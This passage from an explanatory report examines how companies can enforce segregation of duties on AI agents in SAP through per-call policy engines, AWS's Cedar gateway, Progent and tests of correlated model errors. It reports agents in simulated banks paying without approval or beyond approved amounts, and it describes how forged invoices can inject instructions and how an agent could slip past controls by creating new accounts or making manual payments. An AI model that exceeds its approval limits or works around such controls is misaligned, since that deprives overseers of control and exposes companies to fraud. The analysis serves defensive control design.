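| September 1 | Change bank details of vendor 20417 | Allow | No earlier invoice for this vendor |
| September 2 | Post $4,000 invoice for vendor 30112 | Allow | No earlier change to this vendor |
| September 3 | Post $8,200 invoice for vendor 20417 | Refuse | Changed this vendor on September 1 |
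| September 4 | Change bank details of vendor 30112 | Refuse | Posted this vendor's invoice on September 2 |
| September 5 | Post $600 invoice for vendor 51880 in company code 2000 | Refuse | No allow rule covers this company code |
| December 15 | Post $8,200 invoice for vendor 20417 | Allow | The look-back period ended on November 30 |

An access risk analysis would have reported one conflict on AP-01's account and nothing about these calls. The engine let the agent do half of its work and stopped the two calls that would have completed the conflict. The refusal on September 5 enforced the limits of the agent's role, not segregation of duties.

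The last call is the weak point, because the engine allows it even though nobody has checked the bank details that AP-01 entered on September 1. The agent got past the rule by processing the invoice late, which requires no bad intent. If the look-back ran until someone confirmed the new details, the engine would refuse this call too.

#### How much work the rule saves

Whether checking each transaction is better than removing the agent's access to vendor records depends on how often the agent would perform both duties for the same vendor. In the earlier example, if the agent lost that access, employees would have to enter 800 changes a year. Suppose instead that the agent keeps both permissions, handles every invoice and runs under the 90-day policy.

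If every vendor sends an invoice each month, the agent will have posted one for nearly every vendor within the past 90 days. The mirror rule will then block almost all of the 800 changes, and employees will enter them by hand, as they would if the agent had no access. If the company drops the mirror rule, the agent can make all 800 changes, but each change will block it from posting about three later invoices. Employees would post about 2,400 invoices a year by hand, three times as many manual steps as entering the 800 changes themselves.

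The result is better with vendors that invoice only once a year. About 200 of the 800 changes would fall within 90 days after an invoice, and the engine would block them. About 200 more would fall within 90 days before an invoice, and the engine would block those invoices. Employees would take on about 400 steps, half as many as if they entered every change themselves.

If one agent handles a busy vendor's whole account, checking each transaction has roughly the same result as removing one of the two conflicting permissions. The claim that an agent needs both permissions to be useful is therefore sometimes wrong for the most commonly cited conflict. Checking each transaction is more useful when the agent rarely uses both permissions on the same object. A company could replay its past postings to see which situation it is in.

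### AWS's framework for SAP exceptions

In July 2026 AWS published *AWS Agentic Standard Operating Procedures (SOPs) for ERP Automation*, a framework for agents that handle SAP exceptions. It contains most of the parts that a transaction-time check needs. A program polls SAP for new exceptions, such as payments that match no invoice, every five minutes by default. A single agent looks up the company's written procedure for that kind of exception and follows it, calling SAP's OData services.

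The framework has three modes. The agent begins by advising people, who take every action themselves. It then acts under supervision, and finally it resolves cases alone if its confidence exceeds a threshold. When an amount is too large or the agent's confidence is too low, the system emails a person and waits for a reply.

Help Net Security's *AWS gives its ERP agent deny-by-default rules and a separate identity* reports that the framework's agent signs in to SAP with its own service account when it works on its own. When a person steps in, the system passes that person's verified identity to SAP, so the log can separate what the agent started from what a person approved. This matters for conflict rules because the engine can match two steps only if it attributes them to the same party. If the agent changes a vendor under its own account and then posts the invoice under an employee's identity,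 the policy above would treat the two steps as the work of different parties and allow the invoice.

AWS writes the rules in Cedar, its open-source language for authorization policies. The policy engine sits at a gateway between the agent and its tools and blocks any call that no policy permits. A policy can use the caller's identity, the tool, the resource and the arguments of the call. If one policy permits a call and another forbids it, the call is blocked. Help Net Security gives the example of a company that lets the agent read any purchase order but post journal entries only below $50,000. The gateway enforces these rules before the call reaches SAP.

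#### Why the $50,000 limit is not a conflict rule

The $50,000 limit resembles segregation of duties because it restrains an agent at the moment of a transaction, but it is a threshold rule. The engine can decide by looking at one number in one call. To apply a conflict rule, it also has to know what the same party did before. Written side by side, the two look like this:

```
permit  post_journal_entry   when amount < 50,000
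forbid  post_invoice         when caller_changed_this_vendor is true
```

Neither rule can replace the other. If a company put the same limit on invoices, AP-01's $8,200 invoice for vendor 20417 would pass, even though AP-01 had just changed the vendor's bank account. A $60,000 invoice for a vendor AP-01 had never dealt with before would fail, although it involves no conflict.

A threshold limits the size of a single loss, but a thief can stay below it and steal repeatedly. The accounts payable processor in Florida caused a loss of $1,757,082.73. With a $50,000 limit on each invoice, she could have caused the same loss with 36 invoices, fewer than two a month over the 20 months of her scheme. A limit on the total per vendor would catch more, but it too requires a record of earlier calls. Surapani and colleagues name runtime enforcement and aggregation bounds, which limit what an agent's calls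 add up to, as the two main unresolved gaps in agent authorization.

#### Adding a memory to Cedar

Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests. AWS left loops and stateful operations out of the language so that decisions are fast and analyzable, and identical requests always get the same decision. Another program would therefore have to look up the vendor in the history before each decision and add the field `caller_changed_this_vendor` to the request.

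That program must not be the agent. AWS distinguishes information from the caller's sign-in token, which the model cannot alter, from the arguments of a tool call, which the model writes. If the conflict field were an ordinary argument, the model might fill in "false" by mistake, or because a forged invoice contained an instruction to do so. The published policies use the token, the arguments and the clock, but none of them looks up earlier calls, so a company would have to build that lookup itself.

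The framework saves each tool call in an append-only log, along with the authenticated identity behind it and SAP's transaction references. AWS designed the log for auditors and for following a case from start to finish, but the same entries could supply the history for a conflict rule. The log would also have to include changes the agent made by other routes, because the gateway captures only the calls that pass through it.

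Cedar's analysis tool can also catch mistakes like the one that made a rule fail silently in SAP Access Control. The tool turns policies into logical formulas and reports any policy that can never apply. In one of AWS's examples, a policy requires a customer to be in both the gold and the platinum tier, because somebody wrote "and" where they meant "or". A conflict rule that required a single call to both create and update a vendor would contain the same error. The analysis can't report a conflict that nobody wrote a rule for, though, so a policy set with no conflict rules could pass.

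ERP Today reports one use of the framework, at an unnamed global manufacturer with more than 1,000 active purchase orders for custom tooling, worth over $250 million. For each order, the agent prepares an entry for costs that the company owes but has not yet paid. It saves the entries in SAP without posting them, which is called parking, and the finance department approves them. AWS says work that took more than 30 days in each closing of the books now takes minutes per order. Because a person approves the entries, the duties stay separate, so the example doesn't test whether a policy engine could keep them separate on its own.

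### What tests of per-call policies found

Most of the published evidence on per-call policies comes from research on a different problem, indirect prompt injection, in which attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads. For example, an attacker might forge an email with instructions to send money somewhere. This matters to companies with ERP agents because invoices and vendor emails come from outside the company.

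*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks every tool call against a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments, and the system blocks any call that no rule allows. Because nobody can write a separate policy for every task, a language model drafts one from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then tests whether each update would permit anything that the old policy did not. If so, Progent asks for approval; otherwise it adopts the update automatically.

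Shi and colleagues ran Progent on two benchmarks and counted how often attacks succeeded. AgentDojo simulates banking, Slack messages, travel booking and office work, and Agent Security Bench (ASB) has ten other scenarios. The agents used GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

| Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo, no defense | 39.9% |
| AgentDojo, first policy only, no updates | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo, Progent with every update approved | 1.0% |
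| AgentDojo, person reviews the first policy and each wider update | 0% |
| ASB, no defense | 70.3% |
| ASB, Progent with every update approved | 3.9% |

Approving every update was meant to represent a worst case, in which a careless user agrees to everything. Only 6 percent of the updates would have needed approval. Attacks written specifically to trick the policy updates raised success rates only slightly. The zero in the table deserves some caution because the researchers assumed a security-conscious reviewer who would never let the agent send money to an unrestricted list of recipients. They also excluded two AgentDojo attacks that push the agent toward a different but legitimate hotel, because they considered these outside what Progent is meant to stop.

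Progent seems to reduce an agent's usefulness only slightly. Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about the same share of legitimate tasks with it as without it on both benchmarks, though agents using some other models completed slightly fewer. The comparison with a simpler defense is more relevant to segregation of duties. That defense decided which tools the agent needed for the task and removed the others, much as an administrator removes a permission. Agents using it completed fewer legitimate tasks than those using Progent, and it stopped fewer attacks, because it could only block a tool entirely or allow it with any arguments. This supports the idea that a rule about arguments can be safer than a rule about access while also interfering less with legitimate work.

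The benchmarks do not test conflicts, though. None of the tasks runs in an ERP system, and the attacker's goal is usually a single call the user never wanted. Fraud in accounts payable consists of steps that each look normal. An agent whose task includes both changing vendor records and posting invoices could change the record for vendor 20417 and post an invoice from that vendor without breaking a Progent rule. Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't stop attacks that stay within the access a task requires. Its conditions also refer only to the arguments of the current call, so no single rule can refer to an earlier call.

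Progent could still enforce a conflict through its policy updates. After the agent changes vendor 20417, a simple program could add a rule forbidding invoices for that vendor. The new policy permits less than the old one, so Progent would apply it without human approval. Removing the rule at the end of the look-back period would widen the policy and need approval, which would be a sensible time for a person to check the bank details. But Progent creates a new policy for each task, and a vendor change and its invoice may be weeks apart. The company would have to carry the restrictions over between tasks, and nobody appears to have tested this.

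*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises two objections to Progent. The first is that planted instructions could cause the update mechanism to loosen the rules. Progent's approval step partly addresses this, provided the approver is paying attention. The second, which is harder to answer, is that the guarantees hold only if the policies are correct and complete, and people make mistakes when they write them by hand.

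In the vendor example, the seriousness of a mistake depends on where it occurs. If someone forgets to map a tool, the engine refuses the call, and an employee will probably complain within a day. If someone names the wrong shared object, such as the invoice number instead of the vendor number, the engine never finds a match, so it allows every invoice and nobody has a reason to complain.

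## The view that agents cannot separate duties among themselves

Splitting the invoice agent into two accounts, with AP-01 maintaining vendor records and AP-02 posting invoices, satisfies both the access risk analysis and the transaction rule, because the history always shows two different parties. But if both accounts run the same language model, a forged letter good enough to fool AP-01 will probably fool AP-02 too. Some finance and audit practitioners therefore doubt that the second account adds a real check.

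### KPMG's argument about orchestration

KPMG's short guide *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) distinguishes an agent that does one task from a workflow in which an orchestrator agent directs several others. In its example, the orchestrator assigns specialized agents to three-way matching (comparing an invoice with the purchase order and the goods receipt), research into discrepancies, and messages to the vendor, then sends the resolved case for final approval. KPMG warns that such a workflow could undermine segregation of duties by "collapsing traditionally separate roles into a single orchestrated process". A shared model increases the risk because one flaw in it can affect every agent at once. In a team of people, KPMG argues, different perspectives provide a natural check.

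KPMG also describes how an agent may rely on another agent's faulty output because checking it is outside its task. Using different models would not solve this problem. AP-02's task is to post invoices, which doesn't include checking why vendor 20417 changed banks last week. A clerk has no formal duty to check either, but might ask out of curiosity.

The guide says only that workflows "could" compromise the separation, and it contains no measurements. In CFO Upside's *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority*, Irina Berkon, chief financial officer of the blockchain company Metallicus, similarly says that several agents do not necessarily provide independent oversight if they share permissions or vulnerabilities. PwC's *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* asks whether a company whose controls examine one identity at a time would detect a conflict spread over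 several agents. Whether to count orchestrated agents as a single acting party is a separate question.

Dividing duties forces a human thief to find an accomplice. The danger with agents is mostly that somebody misleads them, and text that misleads one copy of a model will often mislead another. Dividing duties between two copies may therefore require no extra effort from the attacker.

### What an independent check is worth

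If two checkers each miss 2% of bad payments, either one alone lets through 200 out of 10,000. If their misses are independent, the second checker stops 98% of the 200 that the first one missed, and 4 get through. If the second checker instead repeats 60% of the first one's misses, it stops only 40% of those 200, and 120 get through.

The result depends on the repeat rate, the share of the first agent's misses that the second also makes. A company can't measure it by testing each agent separately, because both would show a 2% miss rate whatever the repeat rate is. It has to give both agents the same bad payments and compare which ones they miss.

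### How often models make the same mistake

Some leading models do have a repeat rate of about 60%, at least on one task. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means the models always err together. For two checkers with the same error rate p and correlation r, the repeat rate is p + r(1 − p). With an error rate of 8%, that gives 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92, or about 60%.

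Choosing a model from a different company did little to reduce shared errors. When Hossain and colleagues added three Gemini models, errors correlated at 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among the Gemini models. Errors correlated at only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight models (which anyone can download and run). But the small models were wrong about a third of the time, so they would still repeat more than 40% of a leading model's errors. They would probably also stop many good payments.

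Two agents that run the same model can fail on mostly the same tasks. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports on 18,000 tasks in which one agent hands its work to another. When both agents used the same small Mistral model, both failed in 90% of the cases where either failed. If the two agents fail equally often, this means that when one fails, the other also fails about 95% of the time. Some of the overlap may come from the second agent inheriting the first one's mistakes, but the shared model matters too, because giving the second agent a different model significantly reduced the overlap. Using a different model from another vendor did not significantly reduce it further.

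*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on another. Guessing would have produced 33% and 13%. These figures count only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often a second model repeats the first one's error. They also don't carry over to payment checks, which can be wrong about a bad payment only by approving it, so two checks that are both wrong always agree. The more useful finding for payments is that more accurate models shared more of their errors, so a company that buys better checkers may get fewer misses but more overlap among them.

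The evidence is mixed. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked models whether agents' research reports and coding sessions met written requirements, a task closer to checking another agent's work. The errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% to 21%. If that is the share of all errors that the models had in common, the repeat rate for two equally accurate models would be at least 28% to 34%.

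The table applies these repeat rates to checkers that each miss 2% of bad payments. That is a large assumption, since none of the three experiments involved payments.

| Second checker | Repeat rate | Bad payments that pass, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 |
| Same small model (Bhardwaj and colleagues) | about 95% | 190 |
| Another leading model, choosing the better answer (Hossain and colleagues) | about 60% | 120 |
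| Another leading model, checking agents' work (Peng and colleagues) | at least 28–34% | at least 56–68 |
| Fully independent checker | 2% | 4 |

Even the most favorable result for agents leaves at least 14 times as many bad payments as an independent check would.

Banking tasks show both patterns. In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) tested current models from four developers in simulated banks. In one task, an agent had to credit a customer for returned payments and charge the processing fees. All four models charged the same fees twice, in 27 of 32 attempts overall, and in 23 of those the customer received the same wrong total. In another task, Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.7 divided $40,000 among partners incorrectly in 15 of 16 attempts, with identical payments each time, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol always divided it correctly. A second model might have caught the mistake in the partners'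 task but probably not in the fee task. These agents were doing the work rather than reviewing it, and a reviewer told to look for double charges might do better.

Researchers disagree about why different models fail together. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), which studied teams of agents, attributes most joint errors to cases that are hard for everyone. Using copies of one model adds more joint errors, and mixing models removes only those extra errors. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty and found the correlation between leading models almost unchanged on their main test. A clever forgery may fool a human reviewer too if difficulty is the main cause, but a person or a well-chosen model could catch it if the cause is similarity between models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, studied 38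 models and found that some pairs share far fewer errors than others, so a company has some reason to test pairs before choosing one.

### What this view asks companies to do

People who hold this view want a person or a fixed rule at the decisive step. Kenneth Paqvalén, chief financial officer of Aptitude Software, told CFO Upside that he would want a person to approve journal entries prepared by AI before he considered giving it more autonomy. Berkon would let an agent prepare or initiate a payment request but not approve and execute it automatically. For large or unusual payments, he would keep human approval or several independent authorizations.

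Having a person confirm every change of bank details costs much less than having one approve every invoice, and it guards the step where a false account enters the system. If the 40,000 vendors in the earlier example each send one invoice a month, the company receives 480,000 invoices a year. Reviewing them at one minute each would take 8,000 hours, the work of more than four full-time employees. Checking the company's 800 yearly changes of bank details would take about 133 hours, at ten minutes each including a call to the supplier.

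#### Approval for one exact payment

An approval should cover one amount, one payee and one account, so that an agent can't use it for anything else. According to PYMNTS, a news site about payments, finance chiefs are moving approval outside the agent and binding it to these details. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for deploying agents, adds the currency and the execution date. In its design, the service that executes the payment first checks the approval record, a change to any detail requires a new approval, and the agent has no credential for bypassing the check.

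Rupawalla's results show why an agent should not enforce its own payment controls. In nine tasks, agents had to get approval through a review queue before paying. Of 255 attempts that reached payment, 41 broke the rule: 31 paid without prior approval, 5 paid more than the approved amount and 5 paid less. In one case, Gemini read that a revised request was still pending but transferred $51,800, although the existing approval covered only $43,650. Grok made no such errors in 67 attempts, so the problem is not universal, but a company would not want its payment controls to depend on its choice of model.

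#### Separating configuration from approval

One employee who writes the instructions for both AP-01 and AP-02 can commit the original vendor fraud by telling AP-01 to trust bank changes from a certain email address and AP-02 not to question recent changes. The two agents are then in much the same position as the manager's unwitting subordinates in the Amazon case.

Dean Quiambao, a partner at the accounting firm Armanino, told CFO Upside that companies should separate the employees who configure AI tools from those who approve the accounting results. KPMG asks its readers who can create, deploy or modify agents, and how their company approves and monitors that authority. Under *Control 2.8*, part of an unofficial catalogue of controls for financial firms, one person could not initiate, approve and deploy an agent without independent review. Companies can also separate duties for the documents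 that agents consult. *ContextNest* (2026), a system for managing such documents, has a mode in which nobody can approve a version they wrote, and it enforces this rule in the interface that changes a document's status rather than on the screen.

An existing rule library can handle much of this. A company could define a function for changing an agent's instructions, tools or model, and add an access risk for combining that function with payment approval. People perform both duties, so the usual check when access is assigned applies, provided the library covers the system where employees configure agents.

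### Matching software and fixed rules

Critics of KPMG's argument can fairly ask why agents should face a higher standard than the software that performs three-way matching, which companies use without asking whether it is independent. Matching software doesn't need to be independent because it only compares records from separate sources. A buyer creates the purchase order, the warehouse records the delivery and the supplier sends the invoice, so a thief has to corrupt more than one source.

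Orchestration can undermine this arrangement. If agents in one workflow create the order and record the delivery, the match compares records with a common origin. In KPMG's example, an agent also does the matching, reading documents in several formats and following business rules given as instructions. A comparison that used to give the same answer every time then depends on how a model reads a document. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested payment approval and found that checkers reading the same record failed together and that adding a fixed rule engine helped.

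A fixed rule doesn't use a model, so it can't share a model's errors. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) compares a rule checker with other checks on the same agent runs. The rule checker and a check for unsupported claims flagged the same 102 runs, against 87 expected by chance. The rule checker and an alarm trained on past outcomes flagged the same 131 runs, against 136 expected by chance. The alarm overlapped more with the final test of each run, whose labels it had been trained on. Both flagged the same 161 runs, against 93 expected by chance. Independence alone doesn't make a check useful, though, and the rule checker also flagged 160 runs that passed the final test.

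In Rupawalla's tasks, a rule that released only payments matching a current approval would have stopped all 41 violations, but it would not have detected a forged letter. If AP-01 enters a false bank account and someone approves a payment to it, the payee, amount and account all match. The transaction rule for the vendor conflict would also miss the false account when a different agent does each step. Fixed rules therefore resolve the objection for anything the company can calculate or compare, but someone still has to judge whether the bank details are genuine.

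### Whether people check any better

People also approve things without looking. *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026), by the accounting advisory firm Uniqus, argues that when an agent interprets and a person only glances at the result, the agent has in effect made the judgment. AWS has also warned of approval fatigue. Neither measures how often it happens. Reviewers are under pressure at companies such as Garner Health, whose chief financial officer told CFO Upside that it has four accountants for nearly 750 employees and uses Claude for work from bank reconciliations to the monthly close.

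People seem to make more varied mistakes than models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one statement follows from another. Their votes carried about as much information as two independent votes, compared with four to six for people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of three companies' models correlated at 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Both papers tested models that are now old, and both compared people with other people rather than with models. A finance approver usually sees the agent's conclusion first, which may lead them to repeat its mistake. If approvers repeat 60% of an agent's misses, they stop no more bad payments than a second model with the same repeat rate.

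Better information might lower that figure. Quiambao says reviewers need to understand the calculation and have access to the information behind it. For a change of bank details, the reviewer would call the supplier on a number from an older record instead of reading the agent's summary of the letter.

### An experiment that would settle it

The disagreement is largely about repeat rates, which a company could measure on its own records. It would add 10,000 bad payments to a copy of its data and have the first agent check them. With a 2% miss rate, about 200 would get through. The company would mix these into a larger batch of sound payments and give the batch separately to a second copy of the same model, a model from another developer, a fixed rule, clerks who see the first agent's recommendation, and clerks who do not.

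With 200 misses, each repeat rate would be accurate to within about 7 percentage points, enough to tell 60% from 30%. With only 1,000 bad payments, there would be about 20 misses and a margin of more than 20 points. The batch should include forged letters and hidden instructions as well as ordinary errors, since a model may obey text that a clerk would never see. The test should also count the sound payments that each checker stops, because a checker that refuses every payment has a repeat rate of zero.

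If the second model's repeat rate were as low as the rate for clerks who saw the recommendation, the company would have little reason to consider the clerks a better check on errors. If it were close to 95%, the second account would satisfy the conflict rule but stop almost none of the errors that the first one missed.

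## Which conflicts can be decided when a transaction is requested

The vendor conflict is fairly easy to write as a transaction rule because both calls contain the vendor number. Other entries in a rule library involve requests that give a policy engine less identifying information. A request to run payroll specifies a group of employees rather than one person, and a request to open an accounting period doesn't refer to any document. The table sorts conflicts by the information the engine needs when the request arrives.

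| Type of conflict | SAP example | What the engine has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Critical action | Changing the configuration of the live system | Only the call itself |
| One shared record | Purchase order and goods receipt | Who created or changed this order |
| Chain of records | Vendor, invoice and payment | Which invoices the payment covers, which vendors they name, and who changed those vendors |
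| Batch | Pay change and payroll run | Everyone the run will pay, and whose pay the requester changed |
| No shared record | Opening a posting period and posting a journal | Nothing in one call points to the other |
| Several systems | Vendor record in one system, payment in another | Which accounts and records in the two systems belong together |

SAP's access risks don't include the object that links two steps, but the people who wrote a company's library may have known it. *A Step-by-Step SoD Implementation Guide*, published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, analyzes duties by the asset they act on. For example, drafting a purchasing plan may be incompatible with authorizing the same plan. A company that used a similar method may still have the shared objects in its design documents, which would save some of the translation work.

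### Single records and chains

Critical actions are the simplest case. If an agent tries to reconfigure the live system, the engine can refuse or hold the call without knowing what the agent did earlier. A company gets the same protection by never granting the access, so a transaction rule only helps if the agent sometimes needs the action and a person can approve each use.

A purchase order and its goods receipt share one record. Fastpath (2018), a vendor of access-control software, describes how a buyer could order goods for personal use and then confirm that they arrived. The request to post a goods receipt identifies the order, and SAP stores who created the order, so the engine needs little more than a lookup. It doesn't need a look-back period, because the restriction can last until the order closes. An order closes once the company has received and paid for the goods, whereas a vendor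 record can stay in use for decades.

*A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (2026) describes a check of this kind on an agent that submits trades for investment funds. If a trade breaks the fund's mandate and the agent requests an override, the system holds the trade until somebody with override authority, other than the submitter, approves it. The software was not connected to a trading system, so it only recorded the trades it cleared. The design has a service for correlating separate runs of the agent, but the evaluated deployment left it out. Detecting a conflict between a vendor change and a payment would need that service, because the two usually happen in different runs.

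Checking a payment also involves a chain of records. An agent that pays suppliers through SAP's payment program can pay hundreds of vendors with a single request. According to SAP's *Running the Payment Program*, a user sets parameters such as company codes, payment methods and supplier accounts, and the program picks the invoices to pay. Before paying anyone, the program produces a proposal, which groups the invoices into payments and assigns bank details. For each payment in the proposal, the engine can then find the invoices and their vendors, and look up who changed those vendors' records.

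When the engine finds a match, it can block that invoice and let the rest of the run continue. SAP moves a blocked item to a list of exceptions and reduces the outgoing payment by that amount. An SAP support note describes users who edited invoices to block them after the program had created the proposal, and the program paid the invoices anyway. In the public cloud edition of S/4HANA, the result can depend on the app. SAP describes one app that prevents changes to the block on an item already in a payment run, and another that saves a block without an error. The engine therefore has to place its block in the proposal. It should also use a type of block that the agent can't remove, because clerks can edit some blocks in a proposal, and the company's settings determine which ones.

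### Payroll runs

SAP's list of payroll conflicts includes changing an employee's salary with transaction PA30 and then processing the payroll with PA03 and PAUX. The salary change affects one person, but the payroll run pays everyone in a payroll area. Researchers use the term "instance-spanning constraints" for restrictions that cover several runs of a process. According to *Classification and Formalization of Instance-Spanning Constraints in Process-driven Applications*, software only partly supported them when the paper was published.

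Suppose an agent changes the pay data of 40 of a company's 2,000 employees during the month and then asks to run the payroll. The engine can refuse the run, remove the 40 employees from it, or hold it for review.

Refusing the run leaves all 2,000 employees unpaid until another party starts it, although the agent changed the pay of only 40 of them. This would happen every month, since one change is enough to trigger the rule. For an agent that regularly changes pay, refusing the run has the same effect as withholding access to payroll, except that the company doesn't learn until payday that the agent can't run it.

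Removing the 40 employees from the run means locking their personnel numbers. SAP calls such changes "particularly critical" and requires special authorization for them. The engine would need this authorization, but the agent shouldn't have it, since it could then stop anyone's pay. The lock also has to come early because, according to SAP's *Locked Personnel Numbers*, nobody can lock an employee out of the current period once its payroll is complete or the employee has been paid. The 40 employees would be paid late, even if every change was correct. The delay could be short, because SAP's *Processing Payroll with Correction Run* allows up to 99 runs per period for each payroll area, so a second run could pay them after somebody had checked the changes. SAP already has a similar routine for employees whose payroll failed with an error.

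If the engine holds the run, a person checks the 40 changes before anyone gets paid. At five minutes each, this takes about three hours and 20 minutes, and nobody is paid late if the reviewer finishes in time. However, a reviewer with 2,000 people waiting to be paid may not look closely. It would be better for a second person to confirm each change when the agent makes it, so that the run doesn't have to be held on payday. The agent could still run the payroll simulation at any time, since a simulation pays nobody.

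Holding is therefore the best of the three for payroll, while removing single items works better for supplier payments. Most suppliers can wait a few days to be paid, but an employee with rent due may not be able to.

Some batches can't be split. Fastpath lists bank reconciliation and invoice processing as a conflict because someone who does both could hide differences between the bank's payments and the company's records. Reconciliation covers the whole account, so the engine can't leave out the invoices the agent posted and has to block the entire reconciliation if the agent posted even one.

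### How far back a rule should look

The policy for the invoice agent looked back 90 days. Suppose one party makes 1,000 payments in a month, 30 of them to vendors whose records it has changed, and it made 10 of those changes in the last 30 days. A check with a 30-day limit would flag 10 payments, and a check with no limit would flag all 30.

| Check | What it stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
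| Assignment-time check, and the company removes access to payments | All 1,000 payments by this party | Nothing, so another party has to make the payments |
| Assignment-time check, and the company removes access to vendor records | The party's vendor changes | All 1,000 payments, to vendors that other parties maintain |
| Assignment-time check, and the company accepts the conflict | Nothing | All 1,000 payments, including the 30 |
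| Object rule with no time limit | 30 payments | 970 payments |
| Object rule with a 30-day limit | 10 payments | 990 payments, including 20 to vendors the party changed earlier |

If each stopped payment takes ten minutes to handle, the time limit saves only about three hours and 20 minutes a month by letting the 20 older cases through, and the rule then misses two-thirds of the conflicts.

Some of the 20 may be harmless because someone has already looked at them. If the party changed a vendor's record two months ago and tried to pay that vendor soon afterward, the rule stopped the payment and someone had to deal with it. But the rule doesn't record whether that person called the vendor or just released the money. If a vendor invoices once a quarter, the 30 days after a change may pass without any payment for the rule to stop. A thief who knows the limit can also wait a month.

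Data on real frauds suggest that 30 days is short. The ACFE found that billing schemes ran for a median of 14 months before detection, and payroll schemes and check and payment tampering for 13. These figures measure how long the frauds lasted, not the time between two conflicting steps, but payments to a false bank account can continue throughout. If the account receives one payment a month for 14 months, a 30-day rule stops the first payment and may let the other 13 through. The ACFE puts the loss from a typical billing scheme at $6,400 a month, so those 13 payments would cost about $83,000.

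A rule with no time limit has the opposite problem, because its restrictions accumulate. If the party changes the details of 10 more vendors every month and each vendor gets one payment a month, then after a year the rule will stop about 120 of the 1,000 monthly payments. Most of the stopped payments will be to vendors whose details were correct.

Ending the restriction when a second party confirms the change avoids both problems. In this example, that would take 10 confirmations a month, which is no more work than handling the 10 payments that the 30-day rule stops, and no restriction would end before the change was checked.

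SAP's dual control feature does much of this. A company marks certain fields in the vendor record as sensitive. When a clerk changes one of them, SAP blocks the vendor's account for the payment run until a second authorized person confirms the change. The clerk who made the change can never confirm it. *Dual Control Sensitive Fields for Supplier/Customer Master*, an SAP support article on the public cloud edition, says that users can still create purchase orders for a vendor with unconfirmed changes, and that the feature blocks the automatic payment run and check printing but not ordinary manual payments. An agent that posts manual payments would get past the block, so the policy engine would need its own rule for those calls. The company would also have to keep other agents from confirming changes, because a second agent with its own account and the right authorization would probably count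 as the second person.

### Conflicts with no shared record

My Daily Executive's *The 100 most critical and common segregation of duties conflicts in SAP* (2016), a practitioner's list, includes a conflict between maintaining posting periods and reversing many documents at once. A posting period is the month or other interval to which a transaction is assigned in the accounts. A person with both permissions could reopen a closed month and change its results. The request to reopen the month does not identify a journal, and the journal's author may not have touched any record that someone else created.

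Using the accounting period as the shared object, so that whoever opened a month can't post to it, would have much the same effect as withholding one of the two permissions. Someone has to open each month before anyone can post to it, so if the agent opens October on October 1, the rule will block all of its October journals.

Reopening a closed period is rare and suspicious regardless of who posts afterward, so the engine can treat it as a critical action and hold the call for approval. To do this, it only has to look up whether the period was already closed. Mastering SAP's *Implement 5 key controls to mitigate risk in your financial closing process* recommends keeping no more than two periods open at a time and regularly reviewing the log of period closings. That review would also help to catch a period that someone reopened by another route.

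Conflicts involving user administration are harder still to decide. An agent that can manage user accounts, through SU01 or an equivalent service, can create a new account with permission to pay vendors. If it then changes vendor 20417 under its own account and pays the vendor under the new one, the history shows two users and the rule allows the payment. To detect the conflict, the engine would have to know who controls every account, and the agent can change that by creating accounts.

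### Conflicts across several systems

*Benefits and Challenges of Implementing Cross-System SoD Monitoring Using SAP GRC* (Pandya, 2022) describes a development bank that wanted to find conflicts across SAP, its treasury, loan and currency systems, and SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment instructions. Employees had been comparing each user's access by hand. SAP's rule set covered only SAP's own financial and purchasing systems, so the project team listed every permission in the other systems, grouped the permissions into functions and wrote the risks itself. It loaded the data into SAP's access-control software through 11 files. The project took about ten months.

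Some people's user IDs in the other systems didn't follow the bank's standard, and the software failed to recognize them. The team corrected these IDs by hand in the files. An agent with a separate account in each system would also need its IDs matched across systems.

The bank's team matched users and permissions across systems, but a check at transaction time would also have to match records. If vendor 20417 in SAP is counterparty C-881 in the treasury system, the check will miss the conflict unless somebody has linked the two numbers. It would also need each system's history almost immediately. Loading files is good enough for a periodic review, but an agent could change a vendor in one system and pay it from another before the next load.

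### What the ERP system enforces on its own

A company might hope that its ERP system will stop an agent from breaking business rules when the policy engine doesn't. Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) tested this indirectly in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* They set up a fictional company in Odoo 19, an ERP system with an open-source core, and gave live access to a coding agent, which writes and runs its own programs. In each of 20 scenarios, the agent received a task and a set of policies. One task was to fill two orders for office chairs while keeping a gross margin of at least 25%. The researchers then compared the database with the correct result. They used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both since superseded.

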